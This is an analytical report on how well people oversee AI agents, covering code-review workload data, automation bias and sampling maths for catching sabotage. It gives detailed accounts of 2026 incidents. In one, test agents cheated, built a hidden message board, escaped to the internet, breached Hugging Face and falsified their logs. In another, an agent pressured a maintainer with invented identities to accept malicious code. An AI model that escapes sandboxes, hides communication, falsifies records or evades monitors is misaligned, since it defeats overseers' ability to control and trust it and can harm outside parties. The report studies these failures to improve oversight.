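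Planted errors also make errors less rare, so they might help with reviewers' vigilance as well as their pay. Direct evidence is limited, because Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations that assume people respond to incentives as the model predicts. In those simulations, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. The experiments with real people described earlier offer some indirect support. Developers found far more flaws after a hint that security mattered, and programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing that they had missed some.

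Reviewers may learn to recognise artificial errors, so Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI really made and people later corrected. This keeps the errors realistic but trains reviewers on mistakes somebody has already caught. In software, the team must also remove every planted error before release.

Rotating reviewers is popular advice, but less evidence supports it. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* lists rotation among Le and Kunz's suggestions, though none of their six experiments tested it. Anthropic's figures suggest the benefit could be modest. If rotation kept every reviewer as fresh as at the start of a session, the testers would have refused about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 13.6%.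 Rotation might also weaken the sense that any one person is responsible for the result.

Forced delay is a kind of cognitive forcing function, a deliberate obstacle that makes people think before they accept an answer. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues that used such obstacles to reduce overreliance, but notes that many interventions depend on users being aware of their own limits. A countdown that delays the approve button would give reviewers time but no specific task. Asking them to commit to their own judgement first is more promising, given the finding about clinicians. A code reviewer could write down what a correct change should do, and one case that might break it, before opening the agent's version. This would take longer, so it suits a few important changes better than a queue of hundreds.

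General warnings seem to be the weakest remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when given flawed advice, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent automation bias. The security hint worked much better, probably because it told developers what to look for in the code they were reviewing.

### When trusting the agent is rational

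When a system is nearly always right, a reviewer who relies on it and approves some actions without reading them is not necessarily biased or inattentive. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers verify as much as is worthwhile for them, which is sometimes very little. Reading every routine command also leaves a person less time for the few decisions that matter.

The argument depends on the past error rate being a good guide to the next output. If a team checks 3,000 outputs perfectly and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. If its reviewers catch only half of all errors, it would need to check 6,000 outputs and find no errors to be equally confident. The past error rate is a good guide to accidental errors as long as the agent keeps doing similar work.

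An agent's past errors are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate ones. An agent that saved its errors for work that nobody reads would have as clean a record as an honest agent. It could also choose where an error would do the most damage, so the average cost of past errors wouldn't help much either. Even a tiny chance of sabotage can justify a check if the damage would be large enough. If one output in 100,000 were sabotaged at a cost of $100 million, a $50 check that caught only a tenth of such cases would prevent $100 in losses on average. However, nobody knows the real probability of sabotage.

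Trust can still be reasonable when sabotage is possible, as long as no single act can do much harm. Suppose a team checks a random 10% of outputs, the agent can't predict which, and each check has a 50% chance of exposing sabotage. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of being caught. If the agent needs 20 attempts to do serious damage, the chance of catching at least one is about 64%, assuming reviewers don't miss the same kind of flaw every time. A 5% chance is far too low for an act that can do all its damage at once, such as deleting a production database, and a long record of good behaviour is a poor reason to skip the check.

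Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, but they may be out of practice by then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation erodes the skills that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare cases that need them most. If so, a reviewer who at first just doesn't pay attention could eventually become unable to understand the work.

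## Data and surveys on review volume in software teams

Reviewers in experiments get a few items and a set time for each, while reviewers at work face a continuous queue. Company records leave little doubt that this queue has grown much faster than the number of reviewers since coding agents arrived. The records are far less informative about how many flaws get through, because teams can't count mistakes they never noticed.

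*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of significant lines per code change merged by a person at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the percentages, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

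The two increases multiply:

lines per developer = lines per diff × diffs per developer = 2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

So if both figures cover the same developers and the same diffs, which Adams and colleagues never state, each developer now lands about three times as many lines as a year earlier. A team that used to spend five hours a week reading code would then need more than 15 hours to read all of it at the same speed.

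The same is happening outside Meta. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites data from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, showing that the median pull request grew by 64%.

### One company's review queue

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company met the target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many.

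The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

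People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

The company's median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Such an approval can follow a careful reading, and some changes need no comment. But reviewers with a fixed amount of attention and a growing queue would be expected to produce this pattern. It fits less well with the code having become too difficult for them, since they could apparently still find things to say when they took the time to comment.

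The company's target may have made matters worse because it measured success in merged pull requests, which increase when reviewers approve changes rather than object to them. The company also gave its engineers AI tools without spending limits, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports a different response in a much larger sample. It uses records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events, including code submissions, completed tasks and meetings, at 718 firms.

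Firms adopted coding agents at different times, which let the researchers compare the change at adopters with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If reviews at adopting firms went from 20 hours to 32 while reviews at other firms went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect would be 12 − 2 = 10 hours. The method assumes that without agents both groups would have changed by the same amount. A firm that bought agents because it expected a surge of work would violate that assumption. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long each firm's security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which is plausible but hard to prove.

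*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the new results from the paper's November update, which includes data up to August 2026.

| Change after a firm adopted coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Completed tasks | No significant change | +14%, of borderline significance |

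Much of the extra code was evidently delayed, and the delays showed up in review. Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, reports that the time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. The 49% probably comes from an earlier version of the paper, since the output figures Cross gives with it match those from August. Woodruff reports that in the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

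These reviewers were clearly not approving everything. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew a claim made days earlier that most teams respond to the higher volume by rubber-stamping. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) adds that pull requests at these firms did not get bigger, so the extra requests for changes more likely reflect poorer drafts. Reviewers may also have become stricter, since some firms tightened their approval rules after outages.

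Reviews can take longer without being more thorough. Chen and Stratton also estimated that the labour going into review rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so labour per pull request rose by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357 ≈ 1.06), if both figures describe the same teams. Most of the added review time was therefore probably spent waiting, either for a reviewer to start or for the author to fix something.

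Hiring more reviewers would not shorten the queue quickly. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. One junior engineer the researchers interviewed worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes, and that person had time for the junior's work about once a week.

Reviewers at the company with the doubling target commented on a smaller share of changes, while those at the Jellyfish firms commented more. The target is one likely reason for the difference. Another, which Woodruff raises, is that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. The larger study is the better guide to a typical firm, but the smaller one shows what can happen when managers reward merging.

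### Code written and software released

Agents have also failed to speed up human steps other than review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports their estimates, which are based on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With autonomous agents, saved changes to code rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

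Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This measures how easily one input can stand in for the other, and 0.25 is low. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is the AI's contribution and H is human effort. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) and H stays put, Y rises to only 1.24. Even with an unlimited A, it never passes 1.26. The equal weights are a simplification, but the example shows how a team can have almost three times the code and about a quarter more software. The human effort in H includes testing, integration and deciding what to release, so reviewers can't take all the blame.

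In open-source projects, people seem to be reviewing a larger share of agents' work than they used to. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

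Agarwal and colleagues cite another study, by Yu and others, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true despite their apparent conflict, if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

### What developers say they do

In November 2026, LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and stands to gain if readers conclude that human reviewers can't keep up. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*.

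Most respondents (82%) said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

Also, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them (82% + 47% − 100%) work where agents review their own code and developers also manually review most of it. On these teams, the agent's review supplements the human one, and its value depends on whether the human reviewer looks beyond what the agent has marked.

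Someone who understands the purpose of a change but not each line may not have read each line. The survey did not ask whether more time would have helped, so the 58% does not establish a capability gap. Other answers suggest that reviewers lack information. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system and how much damage it could do.

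Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that nobody can read all the new code line by line and do the rest of their job, "so people skim". At Gill's own company, most low-risk changes ship without human review, and an engineer who ships risky changes without asking for review loses that freedom until their record improves. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes having a coding agent sort a batch of incoming pull requests. In both accounts, people spot-check the code and choose what to check without reading all of it first.

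Spot-checking can work if people check at random or know which changes are risky. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Many teams are probably choosing which changes to check closely by intuition or by size.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) combines 24 interviews with 2,590 survey responses. It is better evidence than a vendor's survey, though it covers a single large software company. Reviewers there were moving towards high-level concerns such as design and intent. Their burden had also grown, partly because pull requests were larger and more numerous and partly because authors took less responsibility for what their agents had written. If an author has not read the code, the reviewer is the first person to do so.

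Developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. AI review may still help, since the most overloaded developers may be the ones who turn to it, but this result doesn't suggest that buying a review tool clears the queue. Developers found it more useful when their organisation set aside time and resources for review, when authors did more of the checking before submission, and when reviewers concentrated on the most important concerns.

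### Whether reading every change was ever the safeguard

Houck and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed on a conference panel and then in print about how much is lost when people no longer read all the code. Both think code review also served purposes other than catching defects.

Houck wants to keep review because it also spreads knowledge, teaches junior engineers and gives a team shared ownership of its code. He thinks much of the overload is self-inflicted. Researchers knew long before agents arrived that reviews work best when changes are small and well explained, yet in a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. Houck thinks AI should take over routine checks so that people can spend their time on changes that need judgement.

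Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, argues that code review comes too late for most of its purposes. A team that wants to compare designs should do so before anyone builds one, and a junior engineer learns more by working beside a senior one than by reading finished code. Tests and security scans can catch what a machine can check. People would then review only exceptional changes, such as those that cross a security boundary, could do wide damage, or touch an unfamiliar part of a critical system. Laycock regards the rule that a human must inspect every change as a ceremony that teams have used to feel confident.

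Neither of them gives figures for how many defects line-by-line reading used to catch. The older experiments suggest that it always missed many, since developers working without AI missed about half of the flaws planted in short programs. Osmani thinks it seemed to work because reading code used to be much quicker than writing it. Senior engineers could keep up with what their juniors produced, and the team learned how its system fitted together along the way.

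That last benefit is the hardest to replace, because reviewing by exception needs people who understand the system well enough to recognise an exception and judge it. At the Jellyfish firms, reviewers nearly always knew the code already, and some of them presumably learned it by reviewing. Laycock would have them learn it through pairing and shared design sessions instead. This might teach them more, but it also takes hours of senior engineers' time, which these teams are short of. Adams and colleagues looked at the same trade-off at Meta and found it favourable so far, because the changes that skip human review there differ from the ones people usually read. They warn that the balance may shift as automation spreads.

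### Flaws that reach users

Suppose that a team submits N changes, a share p of them are flawed, and reviewers catch a share d of the flawed ones. Leaving false alarms aside,

sent back = N × p × d

missed = N × p × (1 − d)

A team's records contain N and the number of changes sent back, but not p or d. If reviewers send back 30 of 120 changes and their detection rate is 75%, then 40 changes were flawed and 10 got through. If the detection rate is 50%, 60 were flawed and 30 got through. The near doubling of requests for changes in the Harvard study is consistent with reviewers becoming stricter. It is equally consistent with flawed drafts becoming nearly twice as common while reviewers catch the same share of them, in which case the number of missed flaws has nearly doubled too.

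The only way round this is to count the flaws that are found later, and few teams do. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said theirs track how much AI they use.

Researchers who have looked for a surge in later damage mostly haven't found one. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In a University of Chicago study of the coding tool Cursor, reported by LeadDev, firms that made its agent their default merged 39% more pull requests with no significant rise in short-run reversals. The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

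Reversals are a crude measure because a team undoes a change only when someone notices the problem soon and decides that removing the code is easier than repairing it. A slow leak of private data would not show up. Bug fixes per developer at the same company rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features and 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether engineers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones that review had missed. Fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

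Other data are less reassuring. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the analytics firm Faros AI on over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs. If these figures cover the same teams, bugs per pull request were about 45% lower (1.09 / 1.98 ≈ 0.55), but users are affected by the total number of bugs. *Beyond Code Generation* also cites the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which linked AI adoption to faster delivery and lower stability. Both the Faros and DORA data are from 2025, when agents were weaker than in late 2026.

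Meta has the closest thing to a count of harm, because it traces production incidents back to the changes that caused them. Changes that went through its automated review system caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. That is weak evidence about the people who reviewed the others, because the system accepts only changes that already look safe. But Adams and colleagues write in a footnote that experts reviewed all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". This awkward wording probably means that a human reviewer would not have caught those flaws either.

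## What the people in charge noticed in the agent incidents of 2026

Incident reports sometimes show what people saw before a flaw got through, which workplace statistics seldom do. The agent incidents of 2026 produced several detailed reports. In the most serious incident, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times in the seven weeks before the break-in.

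### Seven weeks of signs at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work without access to the internet or other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and exchanged notes on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

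| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using a message board, and disallowed internet access | Not stated |
| June 27 | An alert about network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known holes |
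| July 7 | No new sign reported | Resumed security testing |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Agents were back on the public internet just after midnight on July 8, and a new message board appeared the same day.

The alert on July 19 went off because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its data. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue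 AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

### What failed at each date

The team that saw the message board in late May seems to have understood what it was looking at. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told or what anyone decided. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the board in early July, nearly six weeks later. The most likely failure is therefore that the news never reached the people who could act on it.

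The June 27 case is harder to judge. The responders traced the alert to the right test and worked out that its agents were using a message board. They noticed the problem and largely understood it, but misjudged how much it mattered. The alert may have seemed tolerable because an agent in a hacking test can produce suspicious network traffic even when it is doing what it should.

Worse, they also missed that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the evening before. Nobody found out until the service crashed eight days later. A longer look might have revealed it, so a lack of time or attention probably played a part. But the larger problem was again the failure to escalate, because on-call staff apparently settled the matter without the leaders learning what the agents were doing. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who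 may pause a test, which suggests that neither was clear in June.

On July 5 the signs were impossible to miss, and staff handled the technical side well. They took the service down that day, had a rebuilt version running by the next, and told the vendor about the flaw. Two days later, they put similar agents back on the same test, and the agents soon found another flaw that nobody had known about. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders" at this point, although the responders had identified the message board on June 27. The restart shows a failure of understanding as well as this failure of escalation. It took no special expertise to see that agents that had broken into one service to cheat might try again, though this is easier to say afterwards.

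Haste may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two employees who warned top executives that OpenAI's newest models were not properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, and their warning came months before the incident, so it doesn't establish why OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, two days after finding such a serious compromise. The executives' reply is consistent with that quick restart, though.

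The failure from July 11 to 13 was that nobody was reading what the agents wrote. OpenAI already used AI models to monitor reasoning traces, but mainly those of the coding agents its own staff used. Reasoning traces have become less revealing in general, but these would have been useful because these agents wrote very openly about their attempts to cheat.

The agents got out because they were skilled enough to find security flaws that neither OpenAI nor the vendor knew about. But the responders in June and July had enough evidence to decide that a test should stop, and they didn't need to predict the next flaw to do so.

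Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. "Failed to act" fits most of these dates better, because somebody usually did notice. It is hard to say why they held back, because OpenAI's account contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. The on-call staff may have had a good reason to let the run continue, or they may have been dealing with a dozen other alerts that night.

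### The safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it tested them without the safeguards it uses in its products. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous security work, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI says they would have identified the activity as unsafe.

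In OpenAI's experiments after the incident, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. With the product's instructions and software around the model, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

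These results are preliminary. OpenAI knew which runs contained the misbehaviour when it tested them, and it gives no false alarm rate. An extra day's warning would have helped little unless staff had responded differently, since the alert on June 27 had already given them two weeks' warning.

A change to the response rules may therefore matter more than the monitoring. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that a severe alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff who were unsure how serious the problem was could leave the run going. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it. Some sound tests will be interrupted too. If nine in ten unresolved alerts turned out to be harmless, staff would interrupt nine sound tests for each one with a real problem. That is probably acceptable when a pause wastes a few hours of computing,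 but executives in a hurry may come to resent the interruptions.

### Six days to study 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to the company's offices between late July and mid-August, totaling six days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had posted on the main message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

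Nobody could have read all 1,300 transcripts in the time available. They often ran to many millions of tokens each. Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all of them, which is more than 30 working years.

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, which is reasonable after a serious incident. But the test had launched tens of thousands of agents, and studying 20,000 of them as thoroughly would cost $6 million at that price.

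The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case an agent gave a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

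GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. They checked its work by hand where they could, but often had to defer to it because individual messages made little sense without a lot of context. For a while they thought the word PHASEONE meant a stage of a project. On their third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name, and an agent with that name turned out to be one of the main organisers of the cheating.

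The problem was mostly a shortage of time. The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors.

The record was also incomplete and partly false. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified to show a different action from the one it had taken. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. The true share is probably higher, because their automated search had missed falsified entries by the agent that founded the message board.

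OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the two reports are about different logs. OpenAI and the investigators agree that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and neither found much sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. These transcripts are therefore an easier test than investigators might face if agents were trying to deceive them.

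OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, almost all of it between July 7 and 13. The safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting. We therefore have mainly OpenAI's word for when staff noticed things. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found these limits more frightening than the details of the attack.

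### The UK institute's own incident

While OpenAI was still investigating, AISI had an incident of its own. It had set seven models a security challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

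The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

Once people looked, they understood what they saw and had the authority to stop it. They missed it for the three days before because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alert when it picked up the data transfer, so an agent that deceived people without moving data in an unusual way might have continued for longer. AISI concluded that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and therefore decided to add real-time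 monitoring.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' security filters to see what the models could do at their best. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests. AISI (2026) wrote in October that it had also done extensive work on its monitoring and on isolating the agents.

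Even with real-time monitoring, whoever reads the alerts has to make a difficult judgement. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people, so a reviewer who reads such reasoning in a trace might wrongly judge the agent confused but harmless. The researchers recommend treating the harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the reasoning describes everything as a simulation, and reviewers would do well to follow the same rule.

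### A reviewer who refused in time

A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt in the AISI incident. The agent had offered its malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

The maintainer was in a better position to refuse the change than many of the reviewers described so far. It came from a stranger, whom open-source maintainers have less reason to trust than a colleague, and refusing it had few consequences for the maintainer. An engineer who reviews an agent's work for a colleague is under more pressure to approve it, particularly if the company counts merged changes.

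The maintainer also caught the change before anyone at AISI knew it existed. AISI partly credits human review with limiting the damage, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. The report doesn't show how hard it was to recognise the code as malicious, so the case doesn't establish that a typical reviewer would also have refused it.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

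Anthropic found four incidents of its own in old transcripts. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a security test. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed, and staff found it only in August while gathering files for METR.

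Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on Claude recognising misbehaviour by other Claude models. When AISI disclosed its own incident, it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

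The number of known incidents thus depends partly on how hard people look, and only some of those incidents become public. Suppose agents seriously misbehave 100 times, and people catch 90 cases in time and miss ten. When people catch a case in time, they often stop the run and fix a setting, so perhaps three of the 90 become public, along with five of the ten they missed. Oversight would then have failed in five of the eight public cases (63%), but in only 10% of all cases.

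Public cases can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose people catch five cases and miss 95. If all five catches but only five of the misses become public, the failure rate among known cases is 50%, while the true rate is 95%. Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth, because reports leave out both unpublicized successes and undiscovered failures.

It isn't clear what to count as a failure of oversight. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs at AISI (21%), but that rate measures the agent's behavior, not how well people oversaw it. A single alert led staff to all ten affected runs across both models, so the case could count as ten late detections or as one. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board and worked in the same unwatched environment, so counting them as 700 failures of oversight would give one company's mistakes far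 too much weight.

Both incidents also happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Ordinary coding work gives agents less reason to attack anything, but security staff also watch it less closely.

Even the decision on June 27 is hard to judge, because OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts the on-call staff investigated that month. Letting the run continue was an understandable mistake if there were 200 and all the others were harmless, but a much worse one if there were only two or three.

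A company could estimate how often its staff miss misbehaviour by having people carefully examine a random sample of all runs and checking how many of the cases they find were already known to staff. The sample would have to be very large. If one run in 10,000 contained serious misbehaviour, examining 100,000 runs would turn up about ten cases. If staff had noticed five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would still run from about 19% to 81%.

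## Cases in which human checking has kept up

The main reply to the capability-gap argument is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. If all work were like this, reviewers could keep up with agents far more capable than themselves, because they would never have to find the answers on their own.

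The case for human checking is strongest when the agent claims that something exists, such as a factor of a number, a proof or an input that crashes a program, because the agent can hand it over for the reviewer to test. But someone who approves a code change is mostly accepting a claim that it has no harmful flaw, and the agent has nothing comparable to hand over. Suppose a program accepts a million different inputs and fails on one. A reviewer who is given that input can confirm the failure in a single run, but ruling out failures by testing takes a million runs.

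### An answer anyone can check

In October 2026 a Claude model solved an old puzzle about the elliptic curves in US standards for digital signatures. Each curve depends on a seed, an arbitrary number that a fixed procedure turns into part of the curve's formula. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some people suspected it had picked them to create a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation had been that an NSA employee made the seeds from a joke about deserving a raise. The model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time.

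One person could check this by writing a separate program to repeat the procedure, as Valsorda (2026) describes doing in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program starts the generator with a particular second, takes 20 bytes at a time, and discards each candidate that does not give a valid curve. With a starting time on August 16, 1997, candidate number 1,842 is the published seed of the curve P-256.

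This could hardly be a coincidence, because a 20-byte seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. Trying 10,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 would give less than one chance in 10³⁶ of hitting a given seed by luck. So people can check the answer without trusting the model or knowing how it found the answer.

Interpreting the answer took more expertise. Cryptographers had described one way to plant a weakness, but it required about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that the NSA could have got barely 2³⁰ by picking a convenient time, about a trillion times too few. It is still unexplained why the procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published.

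### What a proof checker leaves to people

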